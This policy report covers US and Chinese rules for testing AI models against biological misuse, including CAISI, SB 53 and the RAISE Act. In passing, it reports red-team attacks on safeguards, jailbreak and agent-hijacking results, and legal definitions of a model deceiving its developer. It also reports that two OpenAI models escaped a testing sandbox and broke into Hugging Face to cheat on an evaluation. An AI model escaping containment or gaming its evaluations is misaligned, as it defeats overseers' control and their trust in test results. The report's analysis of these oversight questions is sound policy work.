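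CAISI gets help with biology from the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the institute set up in November 2024. The task force covers chemical and biological security, among other subjects, and brings together experts from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and other bodies. According to NIST, evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the task force. This helps because few people who know how to test language models also know which biological knowledge is hard to obtain.

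Lutnick's 2025 statement gave CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations, and the agreements announced in 2026 also support testing in classified environments. This could make a large difference for biology, because testing whether a model gives useful help with a weapon requires a set of questions and correct answers, and that answer key may itself be dangerous. Companies can hire biologists but cannot grant them security clearances.

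The results then go back to the developer to support what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that CAISI and its British counterpart had attacked successive versions of the classifiers that screen Claude's conversations for dangerous requests, and that their findings had led it to strengthen the system. OpenAI wrote the same month that CAISI had found security flaws in an agent product, while the British institute had tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse. In both accounts, the government reported a weakness and the company decided how to respond.

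If the center publishes its results at all, it does so as the last step. In its May announcement, NIST gave the number of evaluations but not the models, subjects or scores.

### Published results on biology

The fullest public account of the US government's biological testing dates from 2024. The American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published the results that November, then did the same for OpenAI's o1 in December. For Sonnet, the American institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about the everyday work of a research biologist. The model has to read figures and tables, find faults in lab protocols, look things up in databases and work with DNA and protein sequences.

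Human experts did better than the models on most of these tasks. The models did better at interpreting and manipulating sequences, and their results improved when the testers let them use bioinformatics software. That last finding remains relevant because today's agents routinely use such software.

These tests give some evidence about research skill but little about misuse. LAB-Bench covers ordinary biology, and nobody compared novices with and without the model or carried out the resulting plans in a laboratory. The models are also two years old. NIST's list of CAISI news includes the joint tests, but no comparable public report on an American model's biological abilities appears to have followed. Better evidence about uplift has come from the trials by Hong, Zhang and their colleagues, and from developers' tests of their own products.

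CAISI has good reason for secrecy, because a table showing which dangerous tasks each model can do would help an attacker choose one, and the test questions themselves could be harmful. But it could still inform the public by saying which models it tested on biology, whether the developer supplied a version without safeguards, and, in broad terms, whether the results caused concern. Now, a company can say that CAISI tested its model, and the public has no way of knowing whether the test went well.

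### What CAISI has tested in Chinese models

CAISI is more open about Chinese models than about US ones. It can download an open-weight model after release and test it without the developer's permission, and it has no business secrets to protect. But most of what it publishes is about general ability, cyber skills and security.

CAISI's first such evaluation, of three DeepSeek models in September 2025, included obviously malicious requests. When a common jailbreaking method was used, the best protected of the three complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. These figures cover malicious requests in general and do not measure biological misuse specifically. Two months later, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

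CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on FrontierScience, a benchmark that covers biology, physics and chemistry. Its problems are at the level of international science olympiads and doctoral research. A good score shows that a model can reason about biology, but not that it would help somebody do harm. CAISI also combines its benchmark results into one estimate of each model's capability, using a method from psychological testing that accounts for the difficulty of the questions. This is a sensible way to estimate how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, but the combined estimate doesn't show how strong a model is in biology.

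CAISI's published results for Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, are preliminary and draw on a small set of benchmarks. One benchmark measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the American comparison models so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

CAISI measured how easily an attacker could hijack an agent running on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The attacks came through emails, calendar events and documents, and CAISI counted how often the model carried out the attacker's malicious task. Such attacks victimize the agent's user, so they differ from biological misuse, in which the user intends harm.

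These results measure Chinese models' general ability, cyber skills or security, but not their potential for biological misuse, such as how much they would help someone trying to make a pathogen.

### The guidance on misuse

NIST has also written advice for developers on doing this work themselves. It published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, usually called AI 800-1, in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, days before the change of administration. The document's seven objectives are to anticipate misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, decide on release, respond to misuse after release, and be open about the results.

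Under this method, a developer first describes a specific threat, including who might misuse the model and for what, such as a person with some college biology and no professional laboratory. It estimates what that person could do without the model and decides how much extra risk would be too much. It then tests the model, substituting safer tasks where the real ones would be dangerous, and delays release until safeguards bring the risk below its limit. The second draft added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse.

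NIST leaves the limit to the developer, so two companies could both follow the guidance and reach opposite decisions about similar models. The guidance is useful mainly because it makes a company write down its reasoning before seeing the results.

NIST took comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 until March 2025 and, as of December 2026, does not appear to have issued a final version. The document is voluntary and would remain so if finalized, so a company that ignores it breaks no law.

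### The cost of refusing a test

A developer that declines to sign an agreement faces no legal penalty. CAISI cannot fine it, delay its model's release or demand the model's weights. The same is true of a developer that signs, receives an alarming result and releases the model anyway, unless the unpublished agreements contain some sanction, which is unlikely because they are meant to be voluntary. That developer would, however, lose some goodwill and access to classified expertise that it can't buy elsewhere.

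Goodwill matters because other parts of the government can impose requirements on AI companies. Lutnick's statement directs CAISI to coordinate with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls and drafted the abandoned reporting rule in 2024. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways past their safeguards. The article appeared on a small news site and needs confirmation. If it is correct, the letter may explain how the administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to a model that year. It would also mean that the department that invites companies to volunteer for tests has used a compulsory power over models whose safeguards failed.

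Export controls are a poor substitute for a testing law, though. They cover transfers to foreigners, so they may not apply to a model that helps an American novice make a pathogen. An official can also use them against one company without telling others how to avoid the same treatment.

### Five proposals in Congress and around it

Several proposals would give testing a firmer legal basis. The mildest would establish CAISI in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee unanimously approved such a bill on June 25, 2026. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced a similar measure, described by Young's office in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require testing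 by the Department of Energy. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would rely on licensed private evaluators. Cantwell has also published principles for a broader law, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft.

| Proposal | Who would test | Penalty for a developer | Status in December 2026 |
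|---|---|---|---|
| Bills putting CAISI into law | CAISI | None reported | House bill through committee; Senate bill (S. 3952) referred to committee |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day | Referred to Senate committee in September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Private evaluators with a federal licence | Up to $1 million per violation, for each day | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
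| Cantwell framework | Government and third parties | Undecided; could be civil or criminal | Principles without legislative text |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a licence | Not reported | Leaked in October 2026; under revision |

None of these proposals has become law. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

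The House bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and prevent a future Secretary from abolishing it. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, up from at most $10 million for 2026. Obernolte, who also sponsors this bill, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit on how many key technical experts CAISI could hire. The Senate bill, S. 3952 (2026), has supporters in both parties and promotes voluntary standards. As their supporters and Roll Call describe them, neither bill would require a company to hand over a model.

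The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the Senate would cover any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer would have to take part in a federal testing programme and, on request, supply the system's code, training data and weights. A developer that did not comply could not release the system, even as a free download. Testers would try to get past the system's safeguards at least as hard as real attackers would be expected to.

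The bill does not mention biology. Its list of dangers includes "weaponization" by a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another adversary of the government, which could well cover a biological weapon, but the Energy Department would decide how much biology to test. A developer that took part and supplied everything required could lawfully release its model even if the test results were very poor. The programme would mainly gather evidence, since the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

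Obernolte's bill, the FRONTIER Act, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do so is by giving help that "is not publicly available" with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. Information that anyone can find in substantially similar form outside an AI model does not count.

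This comes close to a legal test of uplift and has the same difficulties. It plainly excludes a published protocol. But a model may also explain which step went wrong in a user's failed experiment, a diagnosis that is not in any textbook even if all the facts behind it are. The bill leaves regulators and evaluators to decide whether such help is "publicly available", although the computer-based trials suggest that much of the benefit to novices comes from it.

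The bill's duties depend on a company's size. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report when it releases a new one, including the results of any risk assessments under its own framework. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish that framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit of its compliance. Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would need a licensed evaluator to judge whether its precautions were good enough. A company with $2 billion in revenue and $6 billion in AI spending would therefore face the audit but not the evaluator, however capable its model was in virology. The bill covers only models built for general use, so it would not apply to a model trained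 only on DNA.

The evaluator would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would address any weaknesses, and the evaluator would have another seven to say whether that was adequate. By day 30 the company would have to send the department its response and publish a redacted version of the evaluator's report. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is very open for biology, where it may mean weighing faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic.

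Section 5 of the bill penalises a company for refusing access or missing a deadline, but not for declining to follow the evaluator's advice. Regulations under the bill could make some corrections compulsory. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, a power with no equivalent in the 2023 order. An evaluator who saw such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

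The bill would give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which covers stolen weights, loss of control, certain kinds of deception by a model, and actual harm resulting from a catastrophic risk. This definition leaves out foiled attempts to get help with a pathogen, so Anthropic might not have had to report the five potential cases it disclosed in September 2026.

Under Cantwell's six principles, NIST would write standards for frontier models, and government and outside testers would check those models continuously. To explain how the testers would divide the work, an aide said that testing a model's ability to design a biological weapon might need national security expertise, while a private tester could examine whether agents deceive their operators. Cantwell had already said at a hearing that she wanted biodefence experts and the national laboratories to take the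 lead, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of an AI safety bill on October 16, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act without first persuading a court. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

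### Prospects in the new Congress

Support for some kind of law grew during 2026, mostly because of cyber incidents and fears of losing control of AI, not because of biology. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune negotiated in September (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*), but the talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so a bill without support from both parties has little chance.

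The November elections somewhat changed the prospects for AI safety legislation. Democrats take over the majority in January, and a technology industry coalition has asked the new Congress to set safety standards, according to Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. Members of both parties have also formed a caucus to create AI safety legislation, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*. President Trump can still veto a bill, and in September he dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax".

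### The argument over compulsory testing

Supporters of a legal duty point first to the conflict of interest in the present arrangement. Hawley and Blumenthal told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" in a letter quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for binding federal standards developed with industry, because otherwise only the leading companies can judge whether the tests still match what their newest models can do.

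This argument is stronger for biology. A developer can measure many risks well enough by itself, but it lacks the classified knowledge needed to tell whether an answer about a pathogen would help an attacker. The harm would also fall almost entirely on people who are not its customers, so it has little commercial reason to spend enough on prevention. A voluntary system is also weakest in the cases that matter most, because the company most likely to refuse a test is one that expects a bad result or cannot accept a delay.

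House Speaker Mike Johnson objects that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. Testing a model before release takes time, and a few weeks can matter in this industry. Mandatory testing might also make companies less open with CAISI. Companies now give it models with the safeguards removed, and their engineers can discuss weaknesses frankly with the testers. If the same testers could trigger a fine or a ban, a company's lawyers would probably advise it to share only what the law requires. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by having private evaluators judge the models and leaving the government to deal with emergencies, but an evaluator paid by the company it examines has a conflict of interest.

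Compulsory testing also faces practical objections. A budget of $10 million would pay for few laboratory trials of uplift by CAISI, and a trial as long as the one by Hong and colleagues would not fit into a 30-day review. A government that had to test every large model quickly would have to rely on written questions, which are fast and repeatable but do not cover much of what makes laboratory work hard. Compulsory testing of American companies would also do nothing about an open-weight model that a foreign developer had already put online.

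These difficulties are mostly reasons not to require developers to pass a test. No government has settled how much biological uplift is too much, and trials measure it in different ways, so a fixed pass mark would be arbitrary today. Requiring developers only to take the test and show officials the result would need much less consensus. It would still cost money and cause some delay, but developers could no longer keep a model away from the government's biologists by not signing an agreement. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest to this, although it would have to name biology to guarantee that the tests covered biological misuse.

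## State laws in California and New York

California and New York have each enacted a statute that names biological weapons and places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which is part of what Congress is still debating. California's took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, so only California's is mandatory as of December 2026. Illinois has enacted a law of the same general type, based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the think tank AEI.

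### Who has to comply with SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Newsom objected to the earlier bill because it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings. SB 53 still uses size to decide which developers it covers, but it requires much less of them.

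SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the revoked federal reporting requirement. The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. For example, a model that uses 9 × 10^25 operations in its first training run and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning reaches a total of 1.1 × 10^26, so the law applies. A foundation model must also be trained on broad data, produce general output and be adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so the law does not cover a model of any size that handles only DNA.

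SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all of the civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with a very capable model and $100 million in revenue must still publish a basic report and notify the state of serious incidents, but if it does neither, it faces no fine under SB 53 and no other consequence unless another law imposes one.

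### How the definition covers biological weapons

SB 53 deals with biology through its definition of "catastrophic risk", which Obernolte's FRONTIER Act follows closely, using the same threshold. The definition covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a CBRN weapon, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

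SB 53 does not define "expert-level", except that the term describes the help rather than the person receiving it. A model that outscores virologists on laboratory troubleshooting seems to qualify, though a company could argue that test scores are not assistance. Like the FRONTIER Act, SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, which raises the same difficulty over tailored advice.

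The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill, which is below the casualty threshold. If a developer foresaw its model contributing to an attack of that size, the risk would count as catastrophic only if property damage exceeded $1 billion.

### What a developer must publish

Large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". It must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests models against them, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. Because the definition of catastrophic risk includes biological weapons, a framework that ignored them would be hard to defend.

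When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report. For smaller developers, this covers little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count as release, so a developer can send one to CAISI without publishing a report. Companies will often have good reason to redact biological details. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or national security, provided they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

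SB 53 does not prescribe a biological test. A large developer could satisfy the law with multiple-choice questions, a laboratory trial with novices, or another method described in its framework. California also sets no maximum level of uplift and does not require state approval before a release. A company could publish a summary stating that its model gives dangerous help with pathogens and still release it, as long as its own framework allowed that.

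A large developer that fails to comply with its published framework faces a penalty, so the framework is legally binding. But a company that expects to break a commitment can change it first, because SB 53 requires only that it publish a material change within 30 days, with a justification. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

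### Reports that go only to the state

California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, receives reports of "critical safety incidents". The term covers four situations:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- harm results from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
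- outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone is harmed. A developer may therefore have to report that its model lied to it, but not that the model coached a would-be poisoner who has not yet harmed anyone.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

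Large developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The federal early-access framework of June 2026 has no equivalent requirement for models that a company never releases. California law exempts both the incident reports and the summaries from public-records requests, so outsiders will see only the Office's anonymised overview of incidents, produced annually from January 1, 2027.

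### Whistleblowers and fines

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop these employees from telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. The Act does not include journalists in this list. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe in the danger, but does not have to wait for harm. The same protection covers reports that the developer has broken the Act.

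Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

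Only the attorney general can sue for the Act's civil penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. A public lawsuit over biological weapons probably worries a developer more than the fine.

### New York's amended RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law in December 2025 and the final, amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now shares California's thresholds and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency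 reports as identical. New York's wording is very slightly stricter, since a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California only requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
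| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Internal-risk summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
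| First annual public report | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final deal dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower provisions included in earlier drafts. Employees in New York will have to rely on the state's general employment law for whistleblower protection.

New York adds a filing duty. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the developer's legal identity, main owners and contact people, and must be renewed at least every two years. The developer must also pay a share of the new office's costs. This duty looks a little like Chinese registration, but the statute provides for no review of the model, the statement need not cover biology, and the fine for failing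 to file is $1,000 a day.

The new office's power to make rules could matter more. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements that serve safety and transparency, including requiring companies to submit their frameworks. It might try to use this power to collect reports of foiled attempts at biological misuse, which the statute itself does not require. Developers would probably object that the legislature had already decided which incidents must be reported.

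### Who must be told if a model helps with a weapon

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, when both laws are in force, staff at a large developer read a conversation in which the company's chatbot corrected serious mistakes in a user's plan to produce a dangerous pathogen. The chatbot is available throughout the United States, so New York's law applies regardless of where the company is headquartered.

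If nobody has been hurt, the company probably doesn't have to tell either state. On the natural reading, there has been no "critical safety incident" yet, because the company has not lost the model's weights or control of the model, the model did not deceive the company, and no harm has resulted from a catastrophic risk. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger. Any responsible company would call the FBI at once, but these laws don't require it. On the same reading, Anthropic had no duty under SB 53 to report the five potential cases of biological misuse that it disclosed in September 2026.

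Two rules partly close this gap. If the company promises in its framework to alert the authorities to attempts of this kind, breaking that promise is itself a violation. In California, an employee responsible for such risks may also go to the attorney general if they reasonably believe there is a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company does not report it.

Suppose instead that the user has already released the pathogen, more than 50 people are seriously ill, more are likely to follow, and the conversation shows that the model's help mattered. This is a critical safety incident in both states. The company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. It must report to New York's office by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4, and to California's Office of Emergency Services by March 16, although it has little reason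 to wait once it has written the New York report. New York's reporting period can also start earlier, when the company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if it is still investigating.

The law is least clear in between, when three people are ill. The defined catastrophic risk concerns more than 50 victims, and neither statute settles whether three illnesses mean that it has begun to materialise. Under the narrower reading, a company could wait for the count to rise before reporting, even though a warning could do the most good while the count is still low.

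### Enforcement since January 2026

California does not appear to have obtained a penalty under SB 53, and it has not yet published a summary of incidents because the first is not due until 2027. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, treats California's choices in implementing the law as important well beyond the state.

In February, a watchdog group made the first public accusation of a violation of SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had released a coding model in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI denied the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The dispute concerned the duty of developers to follow their own frameworks, which is also the part of the law most likely to matter for biology.

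In July, two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, reportedly to find information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the episode and that Wiener called the decision to settle for a narrower law a mistake. The hack was a cyber incident, but the same weakness would affect a biological near miss, since most of the law's triggers depend on physical injury or catastrophe.

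Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and sued the company in November. He argues that inadequate safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). It is unclear whether the suit includes a claim under SB 53. Such a claim would not have to call the hack a critical safety incident. It could instead allege, for example, that OpenAI had not followed its published framework. Bonta can also sue under other laws, so the case should not yet count as enforcement of SB 53.

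OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. The company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet tougher cybersecurity requirements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could form a "moat" protecting established companies from newer rivals, but might also be necessary. The published request focuses on computer intrusions and does not mention changing the law's definition of an incident to cover help with a pathogen.

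### The four bills OpenAI endorsed in September

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed four more California bills and called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. All four bills became law that month.

| Bill | What it does | Signed | Does it deal with biology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations | September 9 | No |
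| AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 | September 9 | No |
| SB 1119 | Protects minors who use companion chatbots | September 10 | No |
| AB 1864 | Requires screening by makers of synthetic DNA and of the equipment that produces it | September 30 | Yes, but it does not bind AI developers |

SB 813 and AB 1405 govern who may carry out audits, but do not specify what a developer must have audited. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 does not require such an audit, but the register could make a check of a developer's framework more credible if the developer chooses to commission one or a later law requires it. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told lawmakers that a separate Californian regime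 would add to regulatory fragmentation. But WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) places California alongside Connecticut and Virginia.

AB 1864 is the state law that bears on biological weapons. According to the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), it covers companies that make or sell synthetic nucleic acids in California, and manufacturers of benchtop machines that produce them. They must follow the September 2024 federal screening framework and post a public statement that they do. The penalty is up to $5,000 for each day of a violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

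AB 1864 requires companies to do what the federal framework says they "should" do, but leaves anything "encouraged" as a recommendation. The statute adopts the 2024 version of the framework permanently, so a federal agency cannot weaken California's rule by revising its guidance. Provisions that the framework scheduled for October 13, 2026 or later do not take effect under the state law until October 13, 2027. This kind of screening limits the harm an AI model can do without requiring anything from the company that built it.

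### The federal attempt to override state laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which sought to replace differing state rules with a light national standard. It directed the Attorney General to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones, and called for legislation to override state AI laws more broadly. Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act barely a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026).

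An executive order cannot preempt, or override, a state statute as a conflicting federal law would, so the task force has to persuade a judge. It could argue that a state is burdening interstate commerce, although the Supreme Court made that harder in 2023, when it let California keep a rule on pig housing whose costs fell mostly on farmers in other states. It could also argue that disclosure laws violate a company's freedom of speech by forcing it to publish its views on risk. The order specifically directs the Commerce Department to look for laws of this kind. The speech argument may be the more serious threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they consist largely of disclosure requirements.

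The main court fight so far is over Colorado's AI law, according to Addicting Info's October explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?*. The task force does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Congress has struggled to settle the matter by statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a bipartisan draft that would preempt state laws for three years. It would also put existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The 269-page Great American AI Act combines a freeze on state laws about AI development with twice-yearly audits of leading developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes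 State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic's leaked draft would also displace some state laws. None of these proposals has passed.

Supporters of preemption argue that developers should answer to one set of rules because a model released in one state is available in all of them. OpenAI made a similar argument to Newsom in 2025, warning about compliance costs: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." The argument for federal control is stronger for biology because the relevant expertise and intelligence are in Washington. California's emergency services office is poorly equipped to judge whether a company's summary of its virology tests is reassuring.

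However, the complaint about conflicting rules is weak for these two laws. New York rewrote its statute to match California's, a company can use nearly the same framework in both states, and the heaviest duties do not apply to developers with less than $500 million in revenue. SB 53 also gives way to any federal law that preempts it, and California may let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following federal rules or guidance that are at least as strict.

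Opponents also object to giving up state laws before a federal one exists. Bonta has warned against giving Congress exclusive authority because of its record of gridlock on data protection and AI, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since the December order and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

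The strength of that objection depends on what Congress offers in exchange for freezing state laws. Twice-yearly audits that included biology could reveal more than a company's own summary does. But if the freeze began before the audits did, it would suspend the only statutes in the country that require developers of general-purpose models to explain publicly how they manage the risk of biological weapons. As of December 2026, SB 53 remains in force and New York's law is due to take effect on schedule.

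## China's generative AI measures and the statutes behind them

In China, national bodies write the main rules and provincial offices help apply them, so Chinese developers do not face the American contest between state and federal lawmakers. The most important rules for general-purpose models are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The CAC and six other national bodies issued these 24 articles in July 2023, and they took effect on August 15. They are departmental measures, so they bind companies.

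The Measures do not mention pathogens, toxins or weapons. An official question-and-answer document, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, lists the problems that prompted them: false information, violations of personal information rights, data security, and discrimination. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies control of politically sensitive content as the main force behind China's binding AI rules. Any duty to prevent biological misuse must therefore come from general wording that officials wrote mainly to address other harms.

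### Whom the Measures cover

Article 2 applies the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that offers such a service, including through a programming interface. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives the full text in English. Unlike the laws in California and New York, the Measures set no threshold for computing power or revenue, so a small start-up with a small model has the same basic duties as Alibaba.

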